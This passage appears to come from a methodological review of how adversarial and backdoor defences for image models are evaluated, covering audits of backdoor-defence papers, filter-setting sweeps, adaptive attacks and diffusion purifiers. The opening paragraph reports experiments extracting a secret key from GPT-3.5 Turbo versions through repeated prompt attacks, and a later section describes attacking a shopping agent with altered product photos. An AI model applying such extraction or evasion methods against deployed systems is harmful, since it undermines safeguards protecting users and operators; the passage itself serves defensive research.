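The most common pitfall in Evertz and colleagues' sample was failing to identify the exact version of the model. It was fully present in 74 per cent of the papers, and none discussed it. To measure its effect, they told models to keep a key secret and then made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. They succeeded in 4.6 per cent of attempts on one dated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1 per cent on another. If one team tested a filter with the first version, another tested a rival filter with the second, and both reported only "GPT-3.5 Turbo", readers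 could easily credit one filter with a difference that came from the model.

### 183 papers on backdoor defences

The audit closest to preprocessing defences is *SoK*, the 2025 review of backdoor defences by Abad, Krček and colleagues. They read 183 papers published from 2018 to 2025, all but two from nine leading conferences on security and AI. Only about 5 per cent of the papers reported execution time, and more than half omitted clean accuracy.

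| Share of papers that | AI conferences | Security conferences |
|---|---|---|
| reported the attack success rate | about 65% | about 80% |
| reported clean accuracy | about 48% | about 39% |
| considered an adaptive attacker | about 55% | about 67% |

An attack success rate means little without clean accuracy, because a defence can bring the rate to zero by ruining the model. Some papers that seem to omit clean accuracy may not be at fault. A detector that leaves the model unchanged may have a false positive rate to report instead, and other papers may report clean accuracy under a different name, since Abad and colleagues complain that papers name their measures inconsistently. They also found that most papers did not discuss how the defence affects a model that has no backdoor, though such discussion has become more common over the years.

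Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know the defence, but by their own count 58 per cent of the papers considered such an attacker. The count is better evidence than the claim, although researchers can consider such an attacker and still attack the defence badly.

After reading the papers and running published code, they conclude that researchers found most settings by experiment and gave no clear strategy for choosing them in an unfamiliar situation. This is a judgement, and they give no percentage for it. About 80 per cent of the papers came with source code, so a defender can usually look up the values. Knowing how to change them for a different dataset or model is harder.

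### Sixteen defences at their default settings

Abad and colleagues then ran 16 of the defences themselves, in more than 3,000 experiments. They used three image datasets of increasing difficulty (MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), four model architectures and five attacks, and varied the share of poisoned training images from zero to 20 per cent. They ran every defence with the default settings in its published code.

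Metasift, a defence applied to the training data before training begins, performed very differently on different datasets. It was the only defence that scaled to ImageNet, where it held the attack success rate to 1 per cent or less and kept clean accuracy between roughly 66 and 80 per cent. With the same default settings on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy averaged 12.6 per cent even when none of the training images were poisoned, compared with 82.4 per cent for BadExpert, a defence that did little to stop most attacks. A defender with a few hundred benign CIFAR-100 images would have noticed Metasift's problem before simulating any attack, and any reasonable limit on the loss of clean accuracy would have ruled those settings out.

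To measure how consistent a defence is across datasets, Abad and colleagues introduce the mean absolute difference score (MADS). For each experiment, they take the attack success rates that remain on the different datasets, compute the mean, and find how far each rate lies from it. The score is the average of these distances over all datasets and experiments:

MADS = (1 / (E · |D|)) · Σₑ Σᵢ |ASRₑ,ᵢ − μₑ|

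Here E is the number of experiments, |D| is the number of datasets, ASRₑ,ᵢ is the attack success rate in experiment e on dataset i, and μₑ is the mean of that experiment's rates. Suppose a defence leaves success rates of 5, 20 and 95 per cent on three datasets. The mean is 40, the distances from it are 35, 20 and 55, and their average is 36.7. With three datasets the score cannot exceed 44.4, which a defence would reach by stopping every attack on two datasets and none on the third.

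The performance of most of the defences varied a great deal. But a low MADS doesn't show that a defence is good, because a defence scores zero if it lets 95 per cent of attacks through on every dataset, or if it stops every attack by making the model useless. Three defences scored close to zero. On ImageNet, two of them, Trap and Replace and I-BAU, reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing, and the third, PDB, failed completely. Anyone who reports MADS should therefore also report clean accuracy and the number of completed runs next to it.

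A high score does not prove that the settings are at fault either, because the datasets also differ in image size, number of categories and how well the attacks work without any defence. For example, two of the five attacks were ineffective on MNIST. Isolating the effect of the default settings would require tuning each defence on each dataset and measuring how far its score falls.

Abad and colleagues did no such tuning. They consider default settings the only fair and realistic option, but admit this choice probably made several defences look worse than they could be. Defaults are realistic for someone who downloads a defence and runs it unchanged, but a defender who saw clean accuracy fall to 12.6 per cent would presumably change the settings. The CIFAR-100 result is therefore better evidence about Metasift's published code than about the method. It is also doubtful that defaults are fair.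 Over 73 per cent of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, so many defaults probably suit those datasets, and a method developed on harder images would have an advantage in this comparison.

In their guidelines for other researchers, Abad and colleagues accept comparisons that either run every defence at its default settings or put the same effort into tuning each one. They also recommend tuning and validating defences on several datasets. The obstacle is computing time, since the 2,798 experiments they counted as successful took more than 170 days, and trying ten settings in each would take about 1,700 days.

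Choosing the settings on benign data would take much less compute, because the search would not have to be repeated for every attack and poisoning rate. Sixteen defences, three datasets and four architectures make 192 combinations, so trying ten settings for each would take 1,920 runs without poison, which is fewer than the team performed. The search would have identified the settings that make the model unusable, though not the ones that stop attacks.

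Random variation between runs is another problem when comparing settings, because a sweep with only one run per setting could rank them by luck. Abad and colleagues repeated one configuration ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half. They therefore ask researchers to repeat experiments and report the spread as well as the average.

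### Runs that did not finish

Three of the defences (Compatibility Clustering, AIBD and PDB) did not always finish within 10 hours, the limit that Abad and colleagues considered reasonable. On ImageNet, several runs reached limits of 10 or 24 hours, and some failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. These failures appear as gaps in the results. Averaging only the remaining runs overstates the performance of a defence that fails on the hardest cases, so a paper should state how many runs failed and why.

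Whether 10 hours is too long depends on how often the defence has to run. A defence that inspects a training set or repairs a model runs once, so it could run over a weekend. But one that checks every input while the model is in use, as most preprocessing filters do, may have only milliseconds.

For some defences, running time also depended on whether the model had a backdoor. Spectral Signatures, Reback and CBD took about as long either way. Some of the other defences were faster on clean models, and others were slower, perhaps because they run extra checks when they find nothing wrong. If most of the models that a defender inspects are clean, clean models will account for most of the total running time.

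Abad and colleagues recommend that every paper report the defence's execution time and compare it with the time without the defence on identical hardware. They also recommend reporting clean accuracy when the defence is running and no backdoor is present. Both are easy to measure once the experiment is set up.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 checklist for the narrower purpose of exposing defences that only appear robust. They ask researchers to describe every attack with all its hyperparameters, and not to rely on default values, because earlier researchers adapted those values to earlier defences. They also recommend trying different step sizes and random starting points, checking that doubling the number of steps does not raise the success rate, and plotting the success rate against the attacker's budget, up to the point where every attack succeeds.

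For the defence, Carlini and colleagues' checklist asks for a precise threat model, clean accuracy, source code and the trained model. If the defence can refuse to classify an input, the checklist also asks for a curve showing how the choice of threshold affects clean accuracy. Without source code, evaluators have to re-implement the defence themselves. When Athalye and colleagues tested a group of published defences in 2018, re-implementing them took five times as long as evaluating their security.

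No item covers how the researchers chose the defence's settings, how many they tried or which data they used. No item covers running time or memory either. Published code fills part of this gap, since it contains the final value of every setting and anyone can time it. But it does not show how many other values the researchers tried.

| Subject | 2019 checklist | Audit of security papers | Audit of backdoor defences |
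|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Tune the attack and report all its settings | Assume an attacker who targets the system | Include adaptive attacks and several types of trigger |
| Defence settings | Publish code and trained models | Choose them on a separate validation set | Use defaults for all defences, or equal tuning effort |
| Behaviour on benign inputs | Clean accuracy, and a threshold curve for defences that reject inputs | Measures that suit the application, such as precision | Clean accuracy with the defence on and no backdoor present |
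| Running cost | No item | Running time and storage under practical conditions | Execution time against the undefended system on the same hardware |

The checklist rightly emphasises the attack, because a badly tuned attack can make a worthless defence look almost perfect, while the selection bias calculated earlier is only a few points on 1,000 test images. Both errors favour the defence, and their effects can add up. The warning about an attack's default settings also applies to the defences in the backdoor study, since inventors adapt a defence's defaults to the datasets they had at hand.

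### What practitioners need

Security practitioners have their own reasons to want fuller evaluations. In *SoK: Pragmatic Assessment of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider (2023) attribute practitioners' continued scepticism about advances in machine learning to the limited scope of research papers, many of which aim mainly to show that a new method outperforms earlier ones. These papers often neglect the many factors that affect a method's value in a real system, such as the hardware it runs on. A detector that keeps up with traffic on a research server may fall behind on a company's existing equipment.

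More recent evidence suggests the scepticism is partly justified. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, re-examined the kind of approach for which many papers report near-perfect results on public datasets. Under more careful conditions, including validation across datasets, these approaches appeared substantially less able to detect attacks. An operator's own network is always a new dataset, so results across datasets are a better guide to what the operator can expect.

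## Sweeps of filter settings against fixed attacks

A few papers report enough of their sweeps for a reader to apply a clean-loss budget afterwards and see how the chosen setting would have performed under attack. The clearest example is a 2017 paper on feature squeezing, in which Xu and colleagues put several filters in front of the same classifiers and measured accuracy on benign images and under up to eleven attacks. The attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know about the filter.

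Nobody should therefore expect these filters to reach the same robust accuracies today. In a test on shopping web pages, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, found that robust accuracy with JPEG compression fell from 40.0 to 8.3 per cent once the attacker optimised the perturbation through the filter. The old figures are still useful for checking whether a choice made on benign images leads to a robust setting, at least against the kind of fixed attack used to produce them.

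### Four settings on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, the accuracy table covers two bit depths, a 2×2 median filter, and non-local means smoothing, which replaces each small patch with an average of similar patches nearby.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Clean loss | Robust accuracy, mean of 11 attacks | Robust accuracy, worst attack | Budget that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.84% | – | 2.27% | 0% | – |
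| 5-bit depth | 94.55% | 0.29 points | 20.55% | 0% | 1 point |
| 4-bit depth | 93.11% | 1.73 | 44.82% | 7% | 2 points |
| Non-local means | 91.18% | 3.66 | 53.00% | 11% | 4 points |
| 2×2 median | 89.29% | 5.55 | 77.27% | 38% | 6 points |

These filters have no common scale of strength, so the budget rule needs a substitute. Lin and colleagues compare settings within each type of filter and choose the one with the largest measured clean loss within a limit. The last column shows the result of applying the same idea to all four settings at once.

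Each larger budget brings more robustness, as the rule assumes, but the gains are uneven. Raising the budget from 2 to 4 points adds 8 points of mean robust accuracy, and raising it from 4 to 6 adds 24. A defender who looks only at clean accuracy can't see this difference. Xu and colleagues did not think the bit-depth results were good enough for a filter used alone, even against attackers who don't adapt.

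The example departs from the rule by taking clean accuracies from test images rather than validation images. The choice also depends on which settings appear in the table. Xu and colleagues used eleven filter settings for detection on CIFAR-10, but the accuracy table omits seven of them. If 3-bit depth, one of the seven, lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points, a defender willing to lose up to 4 points would pick it instead of non-local means.

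The robust accuracies for each dataset come from only 100 photographs, the first 100 test images that the classifier got right. The team ran every attack on those same 100, which makes 1,100 attacked images for CIFAR-10. The standard error of the median filter's 77 per cent would be 1.3 points if the attacks succeeded or failed independently, and 4.2 points if all the attacks on a photograph always succeeded or failed together. The filter's 24-point lead over non-local means is too large to be chance in either case, but smaller differences could be.

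### Equal clean accuracy, unequal robustness

The ImageNet results are less kind to the rule.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Clean loss | Robust accuracy, mean of 9 attacks | Robust accuracy, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 69.70% | – | 2.78% | 0% |
| 5-bit depth | 69.40% | 0.30 points | 30.56% | 0% |
| 4-bit depth | 68.00% | 1.70 | 52.11% | 4% |
| Non-local means | 65.40% | 4.30 | 57.11% | 10% |
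| 2×2 median | 65.40% | 4.30 | 68.11% | 22% |
| 3×3 median | 62.10% | 7.60 | 67.22% | 33% |

With a budget of 6 points, non-local means and the 2×2 median filter have the same clean accuracy, but their mean robust accuracies differ by 11 points. Most of that gap comes from two attacks that change a few pixels by a lot, which median filters counter well. Without them, the gap is 2.7 points. The better choice therefore depends on which attacks the defender expects, and the defender can't learn that from benign images.

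The 3×3 median filter lowers clean accuracy by another 3.3 points and does no better than the 2×2 filter on average. Its mean is lower by 8 images out of 900, which is well within chance. However, it does better against the worst attack, FGSM, scoring 33 per cent to the 2×2 filter's 22. The worst case matters more than the mean because an attacker who can try several attacks will use whichever works, so the wider window has a benefit that a paper reporting only the mean would hide. Lin and colleagues go further and score each input on the most damaging of several prepared perturbations.

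With the 2×2 filter, the model also appears to classify attacked images more accurately than benign ones, at 68.11 per cent against 65.40. This is because the attacked set contains only images that the undefended model classified correctly before the attack, while the benign set includes its mistakes. Counting those mistakes as failures would put robust accuracy at about 47 per cent.

Xu and colleagues report two undefended accuracies, 69.70 per cent beside the filters and 68.36 per cent where they describe the model. With the lower figure as the baseline, 4-bit depth would lose only 0.36 points, so a budget of 1 point would be enough to select it. The clean accuracies in the ImageNet rows are all multiples of 0.1, so they may come from a sample of about 1,000 images. Subtracting a filter's accuracy from the undefended accuracy gives the clean loss only if both were measured on the same images.

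On MNIST's handwritten digits, reducing the images to 1 bit lowers clean accuracy by 0.10 points and gives a mean robust accuracy of 62.7 per cent. The 3×3 median filter lowers clean accuracy by 0.48 points and gives a mean robust accuracy of 55.3 per cent. A defender who sets a limit of half a point and chooses the filter with the largest loss within it would pick the median filter, although it is worse on both measures.

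Lin and colleagues found much larger differences at equal loss of clean accuracy. In their test, an AI agent has to choose the requested product from a web page showing five. The attacker knows the agent's model but not the defence, and visibly alters the photograph of a wrong product. The team used 200 clean pages to set JPEG compression, bit depth and added random noise so that none lowered clean accuracy by more than 3.0 points, the loss from a diffusion purifier. A diffusion purifier adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model.

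The purifier kept 87.5 per cent of decisions correct under attack, while the best of the simple filters kept 40.0. On separate pages the figures were 83.2 and 44.0. Two purifiers had the same clean accuracy, 90.5 per cent, but under attack the one that estimated a noise level for each input kept 56.7 per cent of decisions correct, and the one with a fixed level kept 75.0. Benign data are thus reasonable for setting the strength of one mechanism, but choosing between mechanisms requires testing them under attack.

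Benign data can still rule a filter out. On the EfficientNetB0 classifier, Mukta and colleagues measured accuracy losses of 8.2 to 44.8 points on benign images for 14 filter settings. A defender willing to accept a loss of at most 8 points would have used no filter, and would have missed very little, since none of the settings restored the correct label on more than 0.6 per cent of attacked images. The losses are probably somewhat overstated, because they were measured on images that the model already classified correctly, where a filter can add errors but cannot remove any.

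### Pixel deflection

Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, chose their settings on separate images but used attacks to do it. Their defence replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, then smooths the image with a wavelet filter, which separates coarse patterns from fine ones and weakens faint patterns. The defender chooses how many pixels to replace, how large a window to take the replacements from, and how strongly to smooth the image.

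The team searched a small range of values on 300 ImageNet images that they kept out of their results. They chose 100 pixels, a window of 10 and a smoothing coefficient of 0.04 for all six attacks, although they note that the best values may differ between attacks. Tuning the settings separately for each attack would have made the results look better but less meaningful, since no defender knows the attack in advance.

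They plotted the search for each attack but did not explain how they chose a single compromise from the plots. Using separate images removes the bias towards lucky settings, but the settings may still be fitted to the six attacks, which also appear in the final results.

They later measured the effect of replacing more pixels. They used only images that the classifier originally got right, so clean accuracy without the defence is 100 per cent.

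| Pixels replaced | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, mean of six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.4% | 84.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 87.6% |
| 1,000 | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| 10,000 | 80.3% | 71.3% |

A budget of 2 points selects 100 pixels, which is the best setting against every attack. A budget of 6 points selects 1,000 pixels, which loses 3.4 points of clean accuracy and about 7 points of robust accuracy compared with 100. Beyond some setting, the defence removes more of what the classifier needs than of what the attacker added. The budget limits this damage but does not prevent it, which is a reason to keep the budget small.

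Other transformations behave differently. *VALD* (2026), which describes a defence for models that take both images and text, reports that cropping and pixel masking worked best at their mildest settings, while JPEG compression and blur worked better at stronger ones. Applying the budget rule to cropping would therefore move the setting in the wrong direction.

### Filters against an attack on computing cost

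*MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) defends against attacks that slow a model down. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and some versions save computation by dropping patches that seem unimportant. The attacker perturbs the image so that the model keeps these patches. MOAT resizes the image by a random factor, applies a median filter and then compresses it as a JPEG.

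The attack success rate here is the share of the savings that the attacker cancels:

ASR = (F_attack − F_min) / (F_max − F_min)

DeiT-Small, the larger of the two models tested, uses 3.12 billion operations per image without an attack (F_min), 4.54 billion when it drops nothing (F_max) and 3.98 billion under attack (F_attack). The attack therefore cancels 61 per cent of the savings.

Goyal and colleagues tried many combinations of settings and reported three, which they compared on DeiT-Small. Without the defence, the model's clean accuracy is 83.5 per cent.

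| | More accuracy | Balanced | More robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resize factor | 0.95–1.05 | 0.90–1.10 | 0.70–1.30 |
| Median window | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| JPEG quality | 90 | 75 | 30 |
| Clean accuracy | 79.1% | 76.5% | 51.4% |
| Accuracy under attack | 76.5% | 72.6% | 50.0% |
| ASR | 12.1% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

They chose the balanced configuration after weighing attack success against clean accuracy, but gave no rule for the weighing. With a budget of 5 points, they would have chosen the "more accuracy" configuration. Compared with that one, the balanced version loses 2.6 points of clean accuracy and 3.9 points under attack. It saves roughly 0.06 billion operations per attacked image, about 2 per cent of the model's normal computation, which many defenders would consider too little to justify the loss.

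Goyal and colleagues also tried all six orders of the three filters and kept the one with the lowest attack success rate, though they found that order made little difference. They mention one set of 500 ImageNet images and no separate set for choosing the settings. The settings also carried over poorly to the smaller model, DeiT-Tiny, where the balanced configuration lowered clean accuracy from 79.0 to 67.4 per cent, a loss of 11.6 points compared with 7.0 on DeiT-Small. They present the shared settings as evidence that the defence suits any model, but a defender who could accept a loss of at most 7 points could use them only on DeiT-Small.

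Since the attack targets computation, the defence's own overhead matters a great deal. They compared it with a diffusion purifier, in billions of operations per image:

| Model | No defence | With MOAT | With the diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 1.23 | 1.237 (+0.57%) | 595.23 (+48,270%) |
| DeiT-Small | 4.54 | 4.547 (+0.15%) | 598.54 (+13,079%) |

The purifier would clearly defeat the purpose of an efficient model. But the comparison leaves out how well the purifier stops the attack, although it reports this for the other defence. Operation counts are also a poor guide to MOAT's running time, because sorting pixels for a median and encoding a JPEG involve a lot of non-arithmetic work.

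### A sweep printed in full

*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete sweep among these papers. Dithering reduces each colour channel to K levels, much as bit-depth reduction does, but passes each pixel's rounding error on to neighbours that the filter has not yet processed, which keeps local average colours close to the original. A blur can then smooth out the resulting speckle.

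The team tested nine values of K, with and without the blur, on four tasks and under three attacks. The table below gives most of the classification results for DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, under the strongest of the three attacks, the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA). SIA optimises a perturbation to survive random changes to the image but does not take dithering into account.

| Levels (K) | Clean | Under SIA | Clean, with blur | Under SIA, with blur |
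|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dithering | 94.89% | 0.39% | 90.83% | 69.72% |
| 20 | 94.89% | 0.66% | 90.83% | 70.38% |
| 10 | 94.76% | 2.10% | 90.83% | 70.64% |
| 6 | 93.84% | 18.35% | 91.22% | 73.39% |
| 5 | 94.23% | 33.29% | 91.09% | 75.49% |
| 4 | 93.32% | 55.44% | 90.83% | 77.72% |
| 3 | 91.74% | 75.23% | 90.83% | 79.55% |
| 2 | 27.52% | 27.79% | 89.25% | 80.21% |

Without the blur, the budget rule works well. A budget of 2 points selects four levels, and a budget of 4 points selects three, the most robust setting. Two levels ruin the image, which is clear from the clean accuracy alone.

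With the blur, clean accuracy hardly changes between 20 levels and three, so measured clean loss cannot distinguish the settings. For a single filter whose settings have a known order of strength, that order is a better guide. Here, fewer levels mean a stronger filter, and the strongest setting that loses at most 5 points of clean accuracy is three levels. Its accuracy under attack is 9 points higher than with 20 levels.

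Belousov and colleagues call three levels the "sweet spot" based on these same results, and do not mention using separate images to make the choice. But they report the whole sweep, so readers can see how much the choice matters and where it fails. On image retrieval, ten levels with blur beat three levels with blur on both the clean score (82.1 against 77.1) and the score under SIA (75.9 against 71.7). For the largest model in the same family, three levels without blur did best under attack, and adding blur lowered the retrieval score from 88.9 to 83.2. When the team also attacked through the dithering itself, classification accuracy at three levels with blur fell only slightly, to 77.3 per cent.

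| Defence | Images used for the choice | Attacks used in the choice | Part of the sweep shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters in the feature squeezing detector | No separate set named | Yes | Single filters, and the best combination |
| Pixel deflection | 300 separate images | Yes | Plots for each attack, tables for two settings |
| MOAT | No separate set named | Yes | Three configurations and six filter orders |
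| Dithering | No separate set named | Yes | All nine levels, with and without blur |

In the first row, Xu and colleagues picked the combination of filters by its detection rate across all the attacks, although they set its alarm threshold from benign images alone.

### What to report from a sweep

A sweep report should cover the full range of settings, up to the point where the filter ruins the image. *VALD* gives the best configuration of each transformation in one table and the whole range in another, so readers can find the best settings quickly or examine them all. The sweep should also include choices that researchers do not usually call settings, such as the number of random runs and how their results are combined. Prakash and colleagues raised accuracy against one attack from 86.3 to 90.3 per cent by taking a majority vote over ten random runs. Lin and colleagues found that one purifier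 lost 10.8 points of clean accuracy on questions about text in photographs when they averaged four runs, but 4.0 when they took a vote over 20.

Evaluations should report both clean and robust accuracy for each setting, measured on the same model. Mukta and colleagues recommend 4-bit depth for residual networks because it restored 52.2 per cent of attacked images on ResNet50. However, they give the clean accuracy of each filter only for EfficientNetB0, where 4-bit depth lowered it by 43 points, so readers cannot tell how much clean accuracy a residual network would lose with the recommended filter.

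Both numbers must also be labelled correctly. Prakash and colleagues compared their defence with feature squeezing by the share of misclassified images that each method corrects. But their figures for feature squeezing match, to three decimal places, the detection rates that Xu and colleagues reported. For 5-bit depth against one strong attack, they list 95.7 per cent, but the classifier was right on only 68 per cent of those images after filtering. Rerunning the older filters on the new images would have avoided the mix-up.

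The report should also give the attack's settings, since they can create a trend on their own. When Lin and colleagues used perturbations built to survive JPEG qualities from 60 to 95, quality 20 beat quality 50 by 19 points. The lead fell to 10 points when they added a perturbation built for qualities down to 10.

Authors should mark the setting they chose in advance and label the best result in the sweep as such. If they allowed a loss of 2 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, the headline result for feature squeezing would be 44.8 per cent, for 4-bit depth. The median filter's 77.3 per cent would appear beside it, labelled as the best in the sweep but over the allowed loss. For detection, Xu and colleagues similarly reported the result of picking the best filter for each attack and called it "unrealistically optimistic", because an operator would not know which attack was coming.

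Readers also need to know how many settings were tried, including those not reported in any table. The ranges that Goyal and colleagues list allow 36 pairs of resize limits and, if the median windows all had odd sizes, five window sizes. That makes 180 combinations before counting JPEG qualities. They do not state how many they ran, so readers cannot estimate how much of the best result is due to the size of the search.

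Evaluations should report the uncertainty of each figure. Belousov and colleagues write that dithering to three levels with blur beat a diffusion purifier under SIA, by 79.55 to 79.42 per cent. The classification percentages in their table fit a test set of 763 images, which would make the difference one image. In their supplement, the purifier scores 79.95 per cent under the same attack, which puts it ahead.

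Lin and colleagues report 95 per cent intervals and repeat their main comparisons on held-out pages. JPEG compression reduced clean accuracy by 3.0 points on the pages used to choose its quality setting and by 1.0 point on the held-out pages, where the interval ran from a gain of 2.5 points to a loss of 4.5. With 200 pages in each set, they could not measure the loss of clean accuracy precisely enough to enforce a 3-point budget.

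## Sweeps repeated against attackers who know the defence

Most of the robust accuracies in the previous section were measured against attackers who ignored the filter. An attacker who takes the filter into account will lower those figures and may also change which setting is best. A few papers tested the same settings against both kinds of attacker, so readers can check whether a setting that works well against one also works well against the other.

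### JPEG quality

In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) tested JPEG compression at eight quality settings in front of two classifiers, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT). The study shares some authors with *Keep It Real*. The test images were the 3,925 in the validation set of Imagenette, an easy ten-category subset of ImageNet. The attack was a ten-step iterative version of FGSM that, in the results below, could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The fixed version of the attack ignored the compression, while the adaptive version computed gradients through a smooth approximation of JPEG. The researchers used this same approximation as the defence.

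| JPEG quality | ResNet50, clean | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | ViT, clean | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 4.0% | – | 99.9% | 0.6% | – |
| 95 | 99.8% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 99.9% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 75 | 99.7% | 82.4% | 13.7% | 99.9% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| 50 | 99.7% | 96.3% | 18.2% | 99.9% | 15.9% | 3.1% |
| 35 | 99.7% | 97.9% | 19.5% | 99.9% | 32.9% | 3.9% |
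| 25 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 20.5% | 99.8% | 56.1% | 3.7% |
| 15 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 21.8% | 99.6% | 84.5% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 20.5% | 99.2% | 92.5% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 93.1% | 92.7% | 14.5% | 94.0% | 91.1% | 4.2% |

Against the fixed attack, the choice of quality can change accuracy by more than 80 percentage points on either model. Against the adaptive attack, accuracy never exceeds 22 per cent on ResNet50 or reaches 5 per cent on the ViT. The standard error of ResNet50's adaptive figures is about 0.6 points, so the order of the qualities from 10 to 35 is uncertain.

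Räber and colleagues chose quality 25 for their main experiments after seeing these results, saying that it performed well, did not reduce clean accuracy, and had been used by earlier researchers. A limit of 1 point on the loss of clean accuracy would have selected quality 15 for ResNet50 and quality 10 for the ViT. These settings had the highest accuracy under adaptive attack, so the limit would have done slightly better than quality 25, although it does not use the attack results. But even the best setting for the ViT fails on 95 per cent of attacked images.

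The choice mattered more for the paper's main comparison, between JPEG and compressors based on neural networks. Under the fixed attack, the ViT got 96.8 per cent right with a learned compressor called ELIC, about 40 points more than with JPEG at quality 25. But JPEG at quality 10, which has the same clean accuracy as ELIC (99.2 per cent), was only 4 points behind ELIC under that attack, so most of the 40-point lead came from the JPEG setting. The adaptive attack gives better evidence for the learned compressor, since accuracy under it was 19.6 per cent with ELIC and 4.8 per cent with JPEG at quality 10.

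The team also compressed each image several times. After five rounds of JPEG, ResNet50 classified more than 90 per cent of attacked images correctly, even though the attack computed gradients through every round. I doubt that figure will last, because a second compression at the same quality normally changes an image very little, so later rounds should remove little that the first one left. It seems more likely that the gradient becomes less useful to the attacker as it passes through more rounds. One way to test this is to prepare the attack against a single round and then run the resulting images through the five-round defence.

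Adaptive attacks do not always regain the full success rate they would have without a defence. *DRIFT*, a 2026 attack on robot-control models that shares its name with the defence paper mentioned earlier, places a small patch on the robot's gripper, in view of its wrist camera. Its attack success rate is the relative fall in the share of tasks the robot completes, and is almost 100 per cent without a defence. At JPEG quality 50 and below, the fixed attack's success rate was at most 12 per cent on three groups of tasks and 16 to 21 per cent on a fourth. When the attacker included compression at quality 50 in the optimisation, the success rate rose from 2 to 28.7 per cent.

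That is still far below 100, and compression may be worth having for a robot that has no other protection. But the paper reports an adaptive result only for quality 50, so the rest of the sweep doesn't show how well compression works against an attacker who knows about it. Without the patch, the robot's success rate ranged from 71 to 100 per cent across the sweep. The undefended robot completed at least 87 per cent of the tasks in every group, so at least one setting lowered the success rate by 16 points or more, which few operators would accept.

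### Twelve filters in front of a confidence gate

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a small model on a device answers when it is confident and otherwise sends the image to a larger model in the cloud. The attacker tries to make the small model unsure, so that needless requests overload the cloud. The device sent 46.3 per cent of 1,000 benign images to the cloud. Under attack, with no filter, it sent 99.9 per cent.

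The team tested three JPEG qualities (90, 75 and 50), three bit depths, three strengths of random noise, a 3×3 median filter, random resizing, and a combination of bit-depth reduction and median filtering. For the filters without randomness, the adaptive attacker used the shortcut described earlier and computed the gradient as if the filter did nothing. For noise and random resizing, the attacker averaged the gradient over eight random draws at each step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

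JPEG at quality 50 did best against the fixed attack, reducing the share sent to the cloud to 85.6 per cent. Against the adaptive attacks, the share was at least 99.8 per cent for every setting and exactly 100 per cent for six. Repeating the adaptive attacks with two other random seeds changed the results by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The filters also harmed ordinary use. They lowered the small model's clean accuracy from 73.1 per cent by up to 6.1 points, and none of them raised it. They also made the model less confident about benign images, so the share sent to the cloud rose by up to 7.5 points, which is about 16 per cent more cloud work with no attacker present. A defender who sets a limit only on lost clean accuracy would miss this extra work.

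Since all twelve settings fail equally, the best choice is to use none of them, which the clean-loss-budget rule could not have shown.

Gu and colleagues instead propose limiting how many requests the cloud accepts. They set the limits without any attacked traffic, calculating the permitted rates from normal demand and checking the permitted bursts on a separate recording of clean traffic. With no attack, the system turned away about 1.2 per cent of legitimate cloud requests. They then simulated an attacker who spreads requests over 250 identities to stay under the limit for each one. A shared limit on all anonymous users kept delays short, but it turned away 52.1 per cent of the cloud requests from honest anonymous users, who got the small model's answer instead. Without the shared limit, the figure was 2.8 per cent. The shared limit never took effect on the clean traffic, so even the harm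 a defence does to benign users may appear only under attack.

### Diffusion purification

The diffusion purifiers described earlier add noise to drown out the attacker's perturbation, then remove the noise with an image generator. Choosing how much noise to add raises the same dilemma as choosing the strength of a filter.

Computing the gradient through the many denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so early evaluations approximated it. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that these approximations had made the defences look much stronger than they were. Their attack was PGD with 200 steps, a budget of 8/255 and a gradient averaged over 20 random draws. Where the full gradient did not fit in memory, they used a shortened denoising process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, a purifier called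 DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 74.4 per cent when the gradient was computed by the earlier method, and 46.8 per cent under their attack. The accuracy of another purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.6 to 24.1 per cent.

They then varied three settings under this attack:

- **Amount of noise.** They tried 30 to 300 noise steps, out of the 1,000 used in training. More noise always lowered clean accuracy. Robust accuracy rose up to 200 steps and then fell.
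- **Number of denoising steps.** Removing the noise in more, smaller steps improved robustness.
- **Number of rounds.** Repeating the whole process raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, going from one round to two raised robust accuracy from 19.8 to 25.0 per cent and cost 5.7 points of clean accuracy.

A clean-loss budget could therefore guide the number of rounds, and also the amount of noise up to about 200 steps. It works badly for another feature of GDMP, called guidance, which steers the denoised image back towards the input. The version without guidance can be compared with two versions that measure similarity to the input in different ways:

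| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Weaker adaptive attack | PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Mean squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

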